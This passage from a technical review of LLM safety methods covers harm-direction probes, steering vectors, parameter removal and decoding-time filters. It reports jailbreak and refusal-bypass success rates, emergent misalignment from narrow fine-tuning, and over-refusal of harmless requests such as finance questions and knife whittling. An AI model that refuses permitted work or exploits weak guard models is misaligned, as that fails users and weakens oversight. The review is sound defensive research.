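Llama 3 stopped giving unsafe answers, but with matched examples it lost about a third or more of its coherence. Generic examples did better overall, which Bhattacharjee and colleagues consider promising because developers would not need to write matched questions. But generic examples may have done better because they steer the model away from the whole subject, since they leave the topic in the vector, while matched questions cancel it out and leave mainly the harm.

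Steering can also make the text completely incoherent. *SAFESTEER* (Ghosh, Ziser and colleagues, 2025), which continues this work, prints eight randomly chosen answers from the steered Llama 2. Three are strings of words such as "the" and "and", and all three come from the four answers that used generic examples. A judge can count these strings as safe because they contain nothing harmful, so the fall from 80 per cent to zero may be partly due to the model failing to write coherent text.

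SafeSteer is meant to reduce this drawback. It keeps only the largest half of the activation differences, on the assumption that small differences are mostly noise. Its vectors come from a safety-trained version of Llama 2 and can also steer a version without safety training. Ghosh and colleagues compared the quality of its answers with that of answers from two other steering methods, CAA and SEA, on the safety-trained model. The table shows helpfulness scores.

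| Category | No steering | CAA | SEA | SafeSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child abuse | 3.10 | 1.91 | 2.71 | 3.16 |
| Hate speech | 3.29 | 1.96 | 2.77 | 3.46 |
| Terrorism and organised crime | 3.30 | 1.88 | 2.76 | 3.03 |

SafeSteer scored higher on quality than both alternatives and about the same as no steering. But the comparison measured only quality, and the researchers say safety was not a significant concern for the model they used. The result is evidence that gentle steering need not damage the writing, but little evidence about whether it is enough to make an unsafe model safe.

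Separate vectors are meant to allow finer control. For example, a character in a crime game should be able to talk about robbery without producing hate speech. But neither study compares its vectors with a single vector for all harms. Their experiments vary the harmless examples and leave the harmful ones in separate categories, so the gain over a general vector is plausible but unmeasured.

### Fifty-five probes and one direction

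In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) looked for a general direction by training many specific probes. CatQA's 11 categories divide into 55 subcategories, including racial hate, weapons, employment scams and tax planning. For each subcategory, they trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B to distinguish ten harmful prompts from ten Alpaca prompts. The probes' average accuracy was 90 per cent.

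The paper then compares the 55 lists of weights using singular value decomposition, which finds the direction that accounts for as much of the lists as possible, then the next best direction at right angles to it, and so on. In every layer except the second to last, a single direction carried at least 95 per cent of the "energy", which is the total squared length of all the lists. If the lists all had the same length and the same cosine c with each other, that share would be (1 + 54c) / 55, so 95 per cent corresponds to a cosine of about 0.95. By this measure, even the probes for racial hate and tax planning point in almost the same direction.

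The common direction also affected what the model wrote. Without steering, 89 per cent of Llama's responses to a set of harmful requests were safe. Strong steering away from the common direction raised this to 100 per cent but slightly lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test. Against an automated search for prompts that get round refusals, steering lowered the attacker's success rate from 94 to 50 per cent on Llama but left it at 100 per cent on Qwen2 7B.

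Two further results count against a single, general representation of harm. When Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left, the new probes still averaged 87 per cent accuracy. They also tested the original probes on 100 harmful requests from one benchmark and 100 school maths problems from another, flagging a prompt if any of the 55 probes did. A general detector of harm should easily separate the two, but the mean accuracy was 65 per cent, when guessing would give 50. The middle layers did better than this, while the first and last layers missed many harmful requests.

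### Whether the safe prompts produced the common direction

All 55 probes had ten Alpaca prompts as their safe examples. If these were the same ten each time, they could have made the probes look alike. A rough calculation shows how. Suppose each list of weights is simply a difference of means, and write

wₖ = hₖ − s = c + dₖ

where hₖ is the average activation for subcategory k and s is the average for the safe prompts. The term c is the distance and direction from s to the average of all the harmful prompts, and dₖ is how far subcategory k lies from that average. Since the dₖ add up to zero, the direction of c carries at least this share of the energy:

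‖c‖² / (‖c‖² + average of ‖dₖ‖²)

The share reaches 95 per cent once the typical distance between the subcategories and their common average falls to about 23 per cent of ‖c‖. This requires only that the harmful prompts resemble each other much more than they resemble the safe ones, for whatever reason.

Chance alone would produce part of the effect. An average over ten prompts contains random error, and the error in s enters all 55 lists, while the errors in the hₖ are independent of each other. If the harmful and safe prompts did not really differ, the two kinds of error would have the same expected size, and a single direction would still carry about half of the energy. This is only a guide, because the real probes learned from every token of the prompts and were not differences of means. But half is well short of 95 per cent, so the result probably also reflects a systematic difference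 between the two sets of prompts.

That difference may be one of phrasing or punctuation rather than harm. The CatQA prompts that Ghosh and colleagues print are all questions, many beginning "How can I" or "What are some", while Alpaca consists mostly of instructions. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, noticed that the harmful requests in AdvBench, another popular dataset, all end with a full stop, while Alpaca's instructions usually do not. A classifier using only the last character could tell these two sets apart almost perfectly.

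Some details of the 55 probes fit this explanation. They were about equally accurate for every subcategory, although questions on tax planning are surely less distinctive than questions on weapons. For some probes, Shah and colleagues listed the ten words that activated each most strongly. The list for weapons in one layer and the list for data theft in another shared nine words, including "the", "Halifax" and "spokesman". When a program grouped the probes by their weights, the groups were unrelated to CatQA's 11 categories.

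A better test would give each probe its own safe prompts, matched to the harmful ones in topic and style, as GPT-4's questions were in the steering experiments. If the common direction still appeared, it would be much stronger evidence of a shared representation of harm.

There is some evidence that a general direction for harm would still appear under better controls. Llorente-Saguer removed the final punctuation from every prompt and used 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts to fit a direction in each of 12 small models. The test data included two harmful benchmarks not used for fitting, and harmless prompts with alarming words. The average AUROC was 0.982, where 1 is perfect. At a threshold that wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of harmless prompts, the direction detected 80 per cent of harmful ones.

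Llorente-Saguer also removed the direction and fitted a new one, but got a different result from Shah and colleagues. AUROC fell to an average of 0.598 across four models, and to almost 0.5, which is chance, on two of them. The test data may explain the difference. Shah and colleagues tested each probe on a tenth of its data, or about two prompts if they split the data by prompt, all from the same two sources as the training examples. Any leftover difference in style would help the new probes there but not on other benchmarks. The new probes' continued success is therefore weak evidence that harm has many dimensions.

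More than one direction in a model's activations can detect harmful prompts. Llorente-Saguer compared two common ways of reading the activations, one that takes the largest value of each activation across the prompt and one that uses only the final token. The resulting directions were 73 degrees apart, yet both detected harmful prompts well.

### Harmfulness and refusal

Where researchers read the activations matters because a model can represent different things at different tokens. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies two positions, the last token of the user's request and the last of the formatting tokens that follow it. These formatting tokens mark the end of the request and the start of a chat model's answer.

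They averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused and, separately, for harmless requests that it answered, then checked which average the model's mistakes were closer to. At the end of the request, harmful requests that the model had answered were mostly closer to the harmful average, and harmless requests that it had refused to the harmless one. After the formatting markers, requests instead grouped by whether the model refused them. The activations can therefore mark a request as harmless even though the model refuses it, as with one that asked how to "strangle" financial options to make money. This means that over-refusal is not always a failure to recognise that a request is harmless.

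The two positions give two directions, one for harmfulness and one for refusal, and in Llama 2 their cosine similarity was only about 0.1. Steering a harmless request along either direction could make a model refuse. To distinguish their effects, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question asking whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Steering a harmless request towards harmfulness changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but steering it towards refusal generally left the answer at "No", which is itself a kind of refusal. The harmfulness direction therefore changes whether the model judges the request to be harmful, while the refusal direction mainly changes how it responds.

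They then computed both directions for each of CatQA's categories. In Qwen2 7B, the refusal direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.89 with the refusal directions for the other categories. For the harmfulness directions, the average was only 0.6. If each harmfulness direction is made up of a shared part and a category-specific part, all at right angles to each other, a cosine of 0.6 means that the shared part accounts for 60 per cent of the squared length and the specific part for 40 per cent.

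This is very different from the 55 probes, which were nearly identical, even though both studies used CatQA. If 11 directions all had a cosine of 0.6 with each other, one direction would account for (1 + 10 × 0.6) / 11, or 64 per cent, of their energy. The methods differ, since one study used probes on every token and the other used averages at a single token. But a common set of harmless prompts tends to make directions look more alike, so the differences that remain are more convincing.

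Zhao and colleagues also compared specific vectors with general ones, which the studies of category-wise steering did not do. They used vectors from different sources to steer Qwen2 away from harmfulness on harmful requests about hate, harassment and violence. The table shows how often the model then answered "No" when asked whether the request could cause harm.

| Source of the vector | Answered "No" |
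|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 100% |
| Adult content | 100% |
| Average of all categories | 52% |
| Political campaigning | 32% |

The general vector worked about half as often as the specific one. The vector for adult content worked perfectly on hate and violence, so some categories evidently lie close together. This test covers one model and one category, and it measures how the model judges requests, not how safe its answers are. It is still better evidence for steering by category than the steering studies provide.

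The directions were further apart in Llama 3 and Qwen2, both from 2024, than in Llama 2, from 2023. Zhao and colleagues suggest that more capable models may distinguish harms more finely. That would make it less likely that a single direction will become sufficient as models improve, but a trend based on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters is very uncertain.

These differences affect detection. Zhao and colleagues built a detector, Latent Guard, that checks whether a request lies closer to the average for harmful requests or the average for harmless ones. On an unfamiliar set of texts, the version for Qwen2 caught 22 per cent of the sexual content and 51 per cent of the texts about self-harm. After the researchers added a few examples from the relevant category to the harmful average, it caught 94 and 92 per cent. The added examples came from the same dataset, so they also introduced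 its unfamiliar style, which may explain part of the improvement. Tests of other detectors have the same problem.

The version for Llama 2 caught 82 and 94 per cent without any added examples. Zhao and colleagues think its more similar directions help it generalise. But on ToxicChat, it correctly classified only 35 per cent of safe messages, so its high detection rate may come largely from flagging too many messages.

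### Removing the parameters behind harmful answers

Activations change with every prompt, whereas a model's parameters stay fixed after training. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, asked whether different kinds of harmful answer depend on the same parameters. They gave each parameter W a score,

score = W × (∂L / ∂W)

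where L is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a harmful answer. Setting W to zero changes L by roughly minus the score. For a parameter of 0.2 with a gradient of −0.5, the score is −0.1, so removing the parameter raises L by about 0.1 and makes the harmful answer about 10 per cent less likely. They averaged the scores over many harmful answers, picked the parameters with the most negative averages, and excluded any that were also important for ordinary instructions. They then set the remaining ones to zero.

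This removed about 0.0005 to 0.001 per cent of all parameters, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. In tests designed to get round the models' refusals, harmful output fell sharply, while most scores on general benchmarks changed little. Removing the same number of randomly chosen parameters of similar size did not have this effect.

To test whether harms share these parameters, Orgad and colleagues chose them using examples of one kind of harm and measured how changing them affected another. They excluded examples that fit both categories, such as malware that steals personal data when comparing malware with privacy. Changing the parameters chosen using malware also reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm, and nearly all other pairs of categories showed similar transfer. The parameters for different harms overlapped considerably with each other, but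 hardly at all with those for answering trivia questions.

This result is about how a model produces a harmful answer, while Zhao and colleagues' finding that harmfulness directions differ by category is about how it represents the harm in a request, so the two need not conflict. Orgad and colleagues found that these abilities are separable. After the removal, models could still recognise harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them, although they sometimes refused to do so unless the test prevented refusal. Further training on harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers, so the removal had disrupted models' ability to produce them without erasing most of the knowledge behind them.

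The effect was clearest in models with safety training. In models without it, reducing harmful output tended to damage general ability more. Orgad and colleagues tested OLMo 3 7B at successive stages of training. In the early stages, most of the effect depended on the model's tendency to refuse and disappeared when the test prevented refusal. It persisted only from the stage at which the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers. More training of any kind could have contributed, but an instruction-following version of Mistral 7B with no explicit safety training showed no such separation between harmful output and general ability. The shared representation of harm may therefore be partly a product of safety training. If so, it would cover the harms that developers trained the model to refuse and might not extend to others.

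The side effects are consistent with this. The models became more cautious in general, followed instructions less well and refused more harmless questions about finance. Orgad and colleagues expected some spillover, because financial advice is close to topics that models learn to refuse. This is a serious drawback in a system that gives advice, since refusing to discuss pensions does not make its advice on pensions safer.

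### Harm in the request and danger in the answer

Nearly all of this evidence comes from requests that a model can recognise as harmful. An accurate harmfulness direction should classify a question about putting out a grease fire as harmless, but a model that hasn't learned that water spreads burning oil is unlikely to represent the answer "water" as harmful.

Steering cannot give the model a missing fact either. A fixed vector added at the last layer changes the score of each possible next token by an amount that is roughly the same for every question. "Water" would then get about the same penalty in an answer about a campfire as in one about a grease fire. A vector added at an earlier layer can have different effects in different contexts, because later layers combine it with the rest of the text. But those layers can favour baking soda over water for the right reason only if the model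 has learned the difference between the two fires.

One of Ghosh and colleagues' examples shows how different the two problems are. A user asks whether it would be funny to swap their mother's blood pressure medication for sweets. Without steering, Llama 2 agrees completely. With steering, it answers that the plan probably wouldn't work because the mother is strict about her diet and might notice. The researchers present this as a success, and the answer no longer endorses the prank, but it doesn't mention that missing the medication could harm her. They had made the steering vector from examples of hate speech, so there was little reason to expect it to make the model mention a medical risk.

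Levy and colleagues' SafeText dataset would allow a more relevant test because it pairs safe and unsafe advice for the same situation. Researchers could record a model's activations at the end of each piece of advice about kitchens, compute the difference between the safe and unsafe means, and check whether it separates safe from unsafe advice about medicines. If it did, that would suggest that models have a general representation of dangerous advice. A failure would be harder to interpret, since the model might lack the medical facts or might represent the two dangers differently. Quizzing the model on the facts first could separate these explanations.

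The closest evidence comes from another experiment by Orgad and colleagues, on emergent misalignment, which is the tendency of a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour to behave badly in unrelated situations. They trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. Removing a small set of parameters before this training made the misbehaviour spread less to other subjects. In most cases, removing parameters chosen using one kind of bad advice also worked for another kind, so models seem to use some of the same parameters for bad advice on different subjects.

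But removing the parameters behind openly harmful answers did not reduce the spread. The shared parameters affected whether training on bad medical advice led to misconduct elsewhere. More importantly for covertly unsafe text, models with the shared parameters removed still learned to give the bad medical advice they were trained on.

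## 2025 to 2026: returning to constraints applied during decoding

After 2022, most safety work put the constraint into training, a prompt, a steering vector or a separate detector. In 2025 and 2026, several groups returned to the older idea of correcting a model's choice of tokens during generation. Earlier methods such as FUDGE and GeDi relied on small classifiers. The newer methods mostly score text using a large model's activations or a guard model, either of which may contain more of the relevant facts.

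### From a classifier's score to a cost

Controlled Decoding, a method that Mudgal, Lee and colleagues introduced in 2023, links the two periods. It uses a value function V, which predicts from a partial text how the finished text will score for safety. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea with a score that is either safe or unsafe, so V is the probability that the finished answer will be safe if the model carries on writing as usual. FUDGE's discriminator made a similar prediction for attributes such as formality.

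Controlled Decoding and several later methods then choose the next token from

new probability ∝ p(next token | prefix) × exp(−β × cost)

where the cost is 1 − V, the predicted chance of an unsafe answer, and β sets the strength of control. With β at 0, nothing changes. For any other value, the formula gives the best compromise between a low expected cost and a small departure from the model's original probabilities.

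This example reuses the sentence "To put out a grease fire, throw on some", with invented numbers. For "water" and β = 2, the product is 0.60 × exp(−2 × 0.98), or 0.085. The fourth column shows the three products rescaled to add up to 1, and the last column shows the results of the same calculation with β = 10.

| Next token | Model's probability | Cost | β = 2 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| water | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.23 | below 0.001 |
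| baking soda | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.73 | above 0.999 |
| flour | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.04 | below 0.001 |

The model still produces a dangerous recommendation in more than a quarter of attempts at the lower strength, but in about one in 4,500 at the higher strength.

The older formula is a special case of this one. If the cost is the negative logarithm of a classifier's score, then exp(−β × cost) is the score raised to the power β, which is how GeDi strengthened its control. By contrast, a cost between 0 and 1 limits the penalty. With β = 2, a token's probability can fall by at most a factor of 7.4 relative to another token's, however dangerous it is.

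A high β also distorts harmless text. Suppose the text so far is "To open the parcel, use a", and the candidates are "knife" with a probability of 0.5, "key" with 0.3 and "pen" with 0.2. The value function gives "knife" a risk score of 0.12 and the others 0.02. All three continuations are very probably safe, but with β = 10 the probability of "knife" falls from 50 to 27 per cent.

### Intervening only below a threshold

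Einbinder and colleagues published value-filtered decoding in May 2026 to avoid such needless changes. It replaces the gradual penalty with a threshold c. Tokens with a V below c get a probability of zero, and the others keep their relative probabilities. With c at 0.5, the program rules out water and flour for the grease fire but leaves the sentence about the parcel unchanged. This should preserve harmless output. A safety score doesn't measure an answer's other qualities, such as style, coherence or usefulness, so an unnecessary change could harm them without making the answer safer.

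To estimate V, Einbinder and colleagues trained a small network on the language model's activations. The language model generated 16 or 24 answers to each of 5,000 prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B classified them as safe or unsafe. Its labels matched the researchers' on 91 per cent of a sample of 280. During decoding, the program draws one token and keeps it if the estimated V reaches the threshold. Otherwise, it draws up to 39 more and keeps the first that reaches the threshold. If none does, it keeps the one with the highest estimated V.

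The threshold also limits how often the program interferes with safe answers. A correct forecast of the final result may rise or fall with each token, but on average it stays where it is. A forecast that behaves like this seldom drops very low and then recovers. If the model alone answers a given prompt safely with probability p, the share of its safe answers for which V ever falls below c is at most

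(c / (1 − c)) × ((1 − p) / p)

With p = 0.86 and c = 0.3, that is 7 per cent.

A learned V is only an estimate, so this bound may not hold for it. Einbinder and colleagues therefore set the threshold c from data. They take safe answers that the network was not trained on, record the lowest value each one reaches, and set c so that only a chosen share α of these values fall below it. If new prompts come from the same source as the prompts for these answers, the expected rate of unnecessary interventions is at most α. The guarantee covers only unnecessary interventions, so it holds however poor the estimate of V is, but a poor estimate leads to a lenient threshold that prevents little harm.

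The table shows the results on HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations that includes many harmful requests. Without control, 84 per cent of answers were safe.

| α | Answers left unchanged | Judged safe | Judged helpful | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83% | 83.0% | 50.0% | 68.9 |
| 25% | 64% | 89.5% | 47.5% | 65.4 |
| 45% | 44% | 93.5% | 45.0% | 61.7 |
| 65% | 31% | 96.0% | 43.0% | 57.4 |
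| 85% | 13% | 96.0% | 42.0% | 44.7 |

At the mildest setting, the program changed 17 per cent of answers without making the output any safer. It should change at most 5 per cent of safe answers, so it must have changed many unsafe ones too, and these evidently stayed unsafe. A low threshold would produce this result. If c is 0.1, for example, a token can pass even when nine in ten of the answers that follow from it would be harmful.

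To cut unsafe answers substantially, from 16 to 6.5 per cent, the researchers had to allow many more interventions, in up to 45 per cent of safe answers. The method is still fairly described as "selective" relative to the other decoding methods in the comparison, which changed every answer.

The fall in helpfulness is hard to interpret. Under the judge's instructions, an answer is helpful if it does what the user asked, even if that means explaining how to commit a crime, and unhelpful if it offers a safe alternative. A safer system should therefore score lower on harmful requests. When Einbinder and colleagues looked only at prompts that the model had answered safely without control, their method caused no significant loss of helpfulness, while the other methods did worse.

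Filtering can also make individual answers less safe. Asked about Molotov cocktails, the uncontrolled model declined and suggested reading about their history, but the filtered model went on to describe what they are made of. The theory guarantees only that filtering with the true V does not make answers less safe on average.

Einbinder and colleagues also added random errors to V and compared their method with Controlled Decoding. Value filtering produced more safe answers in 14 of 15 comparisons. However, they ran Controlled Decoding with β = 0.2, the weakest setting they tried, which limits the penalty to changing the ratio between two tokens' probabilities by a factor of at most 1.22. They chose this setting to match the two methods' estimated thresholds, so the test is reasonable evidence about robustness but not about which method can make a model safest. On one of the three datasets,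 PKU-SafeRLHF, value filtering had no advantage in the trade-off between safety and helpfulness, although its answers stayed closer to the original answers.

### Checking each claim and going back

A guard model could supply the score instead, which would avoid training a value function for each language model. But guard models are usually built to judge complete messages, and running one on every candidate token would be slow. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) runs the guard model only at the end of each claim, which is roughly a sentence.

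The program treats a claim as finished once it has reached a minimum length and the language model gives a full stop or line break a high enough probability. The guard model then scores the text so far. If the score for "safe" does not exceed the highest hazard score by a set margin, the program deletes the latest claim and generates a new one. If attempts keep failing at the same place, the program disturbs the language model's stored activations, for example with random noise, to make new attempts more varied. The guard model stores its computations for approved claims so that it doesn't have to process them again after each deletion.

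The method assumes that an answer with an unsafe beginning is unsafe as a whole. That is often true of instructions for a weapon, but not of "Many people throw water on a grease fire. This can kill you." A guard model might flag the first sentence before the second makes it a warning. Conversely, an answer can leave out something vital even though each of its sentences is acceptable. The omission may become apparent only at the end, when the program can go back by just one claim.

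C-SafeGen's main contribution is a statistical guarantee about the remaining risk. The risk R of an answer is 1 minus the probability that the guard model assigns to "safe". Developers run the whole system on N calibration prompts and compute the average R. The guarantee is that, for new prompts from the same distribution,

average R ≤ r, with a confidence of at least 1 − δ

where r depends on the calibration average, N and δ. For example, if the average is 5 per cent on 500 prompts and δ is 0.05, r is about 7.5 per cent. The theorem's wording suggests that the limit applies to each answer, but its proof bounds only the average, so individual answers can have a much higher risk. A second theorem lets developers test several settings at once and keep those that meet a target, with stricter statistical tests to allow for the number of attempts.

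The guarantee therefore concerns risk as the guard model measures it. If a guard model were 99 per cent confident that each piece of dangerous cooking advice was safe, a system that gave only dangerous cooking advice could have a measured risk of 1 per cent. Such errors are a realistic concern because Llama Guard 3, which C-SafeGen uses by default, missed most violations in several domains of the Poly-Guard tests.

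Rewriting answers until they pass a guard model makes that model's measurement of safety even less informative. Suppose that 10 per cent of a model's answers are unsafe, and that the guard model flags 70 per cent of these and no safe answers. If the program keeps replacing each flagged answer until one passes, about 3.2 per cent of the final answers are unsafe, but the guard model flags none of them. Measuring the remaining harm requires a different guard model or human experts.

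Kang and colleagues gave two Llama models harmful requests followed by strings of text optimised to get round the models' refusals. Their method had a lower measured risk than the five alternatives, including one that wrote ten answers and kept the safest. All the settings they certified stayed below the target risk of 10 per cent. These results support the statistics, but the same guard model both controlled the output and defined the risk. The experiments also did not measure whether the answers were useful. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate depends on the guard model's quality and coverage, and that new kinds of query could invalidate it.

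### Avoiding examples in text diffusion models

All of these methods are designed for models that write from left to right. A text diffusion model instead starts with a sequence of blanks, predicts words for every position at once, and fills in and refines the text over many steps. This leaves no comparable prefix to base a prediction on.

Yusuf, Jiang and Park (2026), in *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models*, control such a model with a collection of texts to avoid, usually 500 to 1,000 of them. At each step, the program compares the partly filled text with every example and gives more weight to those that match it better. From the weighted examples, it computes how likely an unsafe text would be to have each word in each position, p⁻. It then changes the model's own prediction p to

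new probability ∝ p × (p / p⁻)^b

where b grows with the overall resemblance to the examples. This is close to DExperts with only an anti-expert, except that a set of texts takes the place of a trained model. The program applies the change only in the early steps, since guidance that continues too long can damage the writing.

The choice of examples matters. Yusuf and colleagues had two diffusion models continue toxic prompts from Gehman and colleagues' benchmark, then used Llama Guard 3 to classify the results. The table shows the share of unsafe texts from each model.

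| Examples to avoid | MDLM | LLaDA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 19.8% |
| The same benchmark as the prompts | 32.6% | 14.8% |
| ToxiGen (hate speech) | 32.8% | 17.6% |
| BeaverTails (many kinds of harm) | 33.4% | 16.0% |

Examples from the same benchmark worked best for both models, though the choice of examples made little difference for MDLM. For LLaDA, replacing them with hate speech from another dataset cut the improvement from 5.0 to 2.2 percentage points. Even the largest reductions left most of the unsafe text in place.

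This approach is likely to struggle with covertly unsafe advice because the examples don't explain why advice is unsafe. The researchers also acknowledge that the method treats each position separately and cannot represent how the words in an example depend on each other. This makes it less suited to dangers that arise from a combination, such as feeding honey to a baby.

The method reduced the success rate of one jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals, from 43.6 to 29.0 per cent on LLaDA-1.5. This jailbreak exploits the model's filling of many positions at once. With ordinary harmful prompts, the method also reduced the model's refusal rate from 83 to 6 per cent, while the share of harmful answers fell slightly, from 5.2 to 3.2 per cent. The model may have found harmless ways to answer, or it may have written text that met neither automatic judge's criteria for a refusal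 or a harmful answer. Yusuf and colleagues warn that these judges may be sensitive to style, and state that the method is not a safety certificate.

Output on harmless prompts stayed about as close to reference texts as before. The same procedure works for privacy, where the texts to avoid are training documents that the model should not reproduce.

### Combining several values

A safe answer may still be a bad one, especially for somebody in distress. In *ProSocialAlign*, Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2025) consider refusal too cold in such cases and simple compliance too risky. They control five values at once: sensitivity, empathy, a non-judgemental attitude, truthfulness and helpfulness. Weights that add up to 1 set the relative importance of these values, so a service for people in crisis could give more weight to empathy than a legal helpline would.

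ProSocialAlign has two stages. The researchers train a copy of the model on harmful answers, subtract the original parameters from the copy's, and keep the largest differences. They then subtract this "harm vector" from the original model. Unlike a steering vector, it changes the model's parameters instead of its activations. In the second stage, a separate reward model, which receives the list of weights, helps to choose each token:

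new probability ∝ p(next token | prefix) × r(next token | prefix, weights)^(1/β)

This is again the exponential cost formula, with −log r as the cost, although here a larger β means weaker control.

Training one reward model for five values can cause the kind of interference that Gu and colleagues found between sentiment and topic. An update that improves empathy may reduce truthfulness. Banerjee and colleagues compute the direction of improvement g for each value separately. When two directions conflict, they replace the first with

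g₁ − ((g₁ · g₂) / ‖g₂‖²) × g₂

For instance, if g₁ is (1, 0) and g₂ is (−1, 1), the result is (0.5, 0.5). This is at right angles to g₂, so a small step along it no longer makes the second value worse. The method then averages the corrected directions.

Banerjee and colleagues describe their method as a strict order of priority in which hard constraints first remove harmful continuations and the five values matter only among the safe ones. Their formulas don't strictly enforce this order. Subtracting the harm vector makes harmful text less likely, but neither stage gives any token a probability of zero. In the second stage, a high empathy score can also compensate for a low truthfulness score, which may be acceptable when only tone is affected but not when the text gives a false drug dose.

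The main measure is a weighted sum of the reward scores for each value. On the researchers' own benchmark, which covers seven areas including self-harm and sensitive medical topics, Llama 3 scored 0.829 with ProSocialAlign and 0.693 when it only received the weights in its prompt. Using the harm vector alone gave 0.658, so the vector does not explain the gain by itself. With Mistral, a variant that combined the training directions differently did better on three of five benchmarks. The same models that labelled the training data also scored the answers, which probably makes the method look better than it is. A good score shows that an answer has the requested qualities, but its advice may still be unsafe to follow.

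### Delay, computing cost and useful output

Early decoding methods such as PPLM were often too slow to use. Value filtering avoids most of this delay because a small network scores activations that the language model has to compute anyway before it can predict the next token. The remaining delay comes from rejected tokens, which is why the speed fell by about a third between the mildest and strictest settings.

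C-SafeGen needs far fewer checks. For a 200-token answer with ten claims, the guard model runs ten times, plus once for each rewritten claim. The method took about 7 seconds per answer, or less than 5 with stored activations. Writing ten answers and selecting the safest took more than 40 seconds.

The option that takes the least computation is to make a single decision before the answer begins. *Gradient-Controlled Decoding* (Chiniya, Scaria and Chaturvedi, 2026) computes how the model's parameters would have to change to make it answer a prompt with "Sure" and, separately, with "Sorry". If both changes resemble those for known harmful prompts, the method forces the answer to begin with words such as "Sorry, I can't". This adds 13 to 18 milliseconds before the first token. The method guarantees only those opening words, since the model writes the rest freely.

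Their results also show that decoding methods can block many harmless messages. SafeDecoding (2024), which uses a second, safety-trained model to adjust the token probabilities, let through only 7 per cent of the harmful messages in ToxicChat but blocked 63 per cent of the harmless ones. The method of Chiniya and colleagues blocked 2.5 per cent of harmless messages and let through 27 per cent of harmful ones. Another table in their paper gives false-alarm rates of 7 to 15 per cent for individual models on the same dataset, so the 2.5 per cent figure may be too low. The harmless prompts their method refused include how to whittle a knife and how to ask a roommate to move out without hurting their feelings.

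| Method | Signal | Hazards tested | Access required | Delay | Effect on useful output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-filtered decoding | Predicted safety of the finished answer | Harmful requests from three general datasets | Activations and token sampling | 69 tokens per second at the mildest setting, 45 at the strictest | Little loss on answers that were already safe |
| C-SafeGen | Guard model at the end of each claim | Harmful requests, with jailbreaks | Token probabilities and stored activations | Under 5 seconds per answer, against over 40 for the best of ten | Not measured |
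| Safety-aware denoiser | Texts to avoid | Toxic text, jailbreaks, copied training text | Predictions at each step | About 1/29 of the time of FK Steering, a rival method | Harmless text almost unchanged, but far fewer refusals of harmful prompts |
| ProSocialAlign | Harm vector and a reward model for five values | Harmful and sensitive requests, including self-harm | Parameters and token probabilities | A second model runs for every token | Closer match to the requested values |
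| Gradient-Controlled Decoding | Parameter changes implied by the prompt | Harmful requests, and harmless ones with alarming words | Gradients and token sampling | 13 to 18 milliseconds per answer | 2.5 to 3.3% of harmless prompts blocked, or more in another table |

The delays come from different models and hardware, so they indicate only the rough cost of each approach.

### Unfamiliar hazards and innocent questions

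In their main experiments, none of these researchers held out a hazard category to test transfer to a new kind of harm. Einbinder and colleagues trained and tested each value function on the same dataset. Yusuf and colleagues came closer when they changed their examples, but they changed the dataset as well as the harm. Chiniya and colleagues calibrated their detector on only ten unsafe prompts, about subjects such as bombs and fake news, yet it also recognised a request to hide a camera in a sister's room. This result is encouraging, but the underlying model's earlier safety training probably covered such requests.

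They also did not test covertly unsafe advice in reply to innocent questions. Gradient-Controlled Decoding could not prevent such advice, because it examines only the prompt, which is harmless. The other methods act on the answer, so they could prevent it if their signal detected it.

A value function with the right knowledge would have an advantage here because it scores a partial response by where it is likely to lead. It could give "throw on some" a low value before the next word was generated, and so steer the model towards "cover the pan with a lid". Levy and colleagues' SafeText scenarios would be a natural test. But a filter can choose only among the tokens sampled from the model. If the safe continuation has a probability of 1 per cent, it appears among 40 draws only about a third of the time. Otherwise, the program takes the least dangerous token drawn, which may still be unsafe,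 such as "flour".
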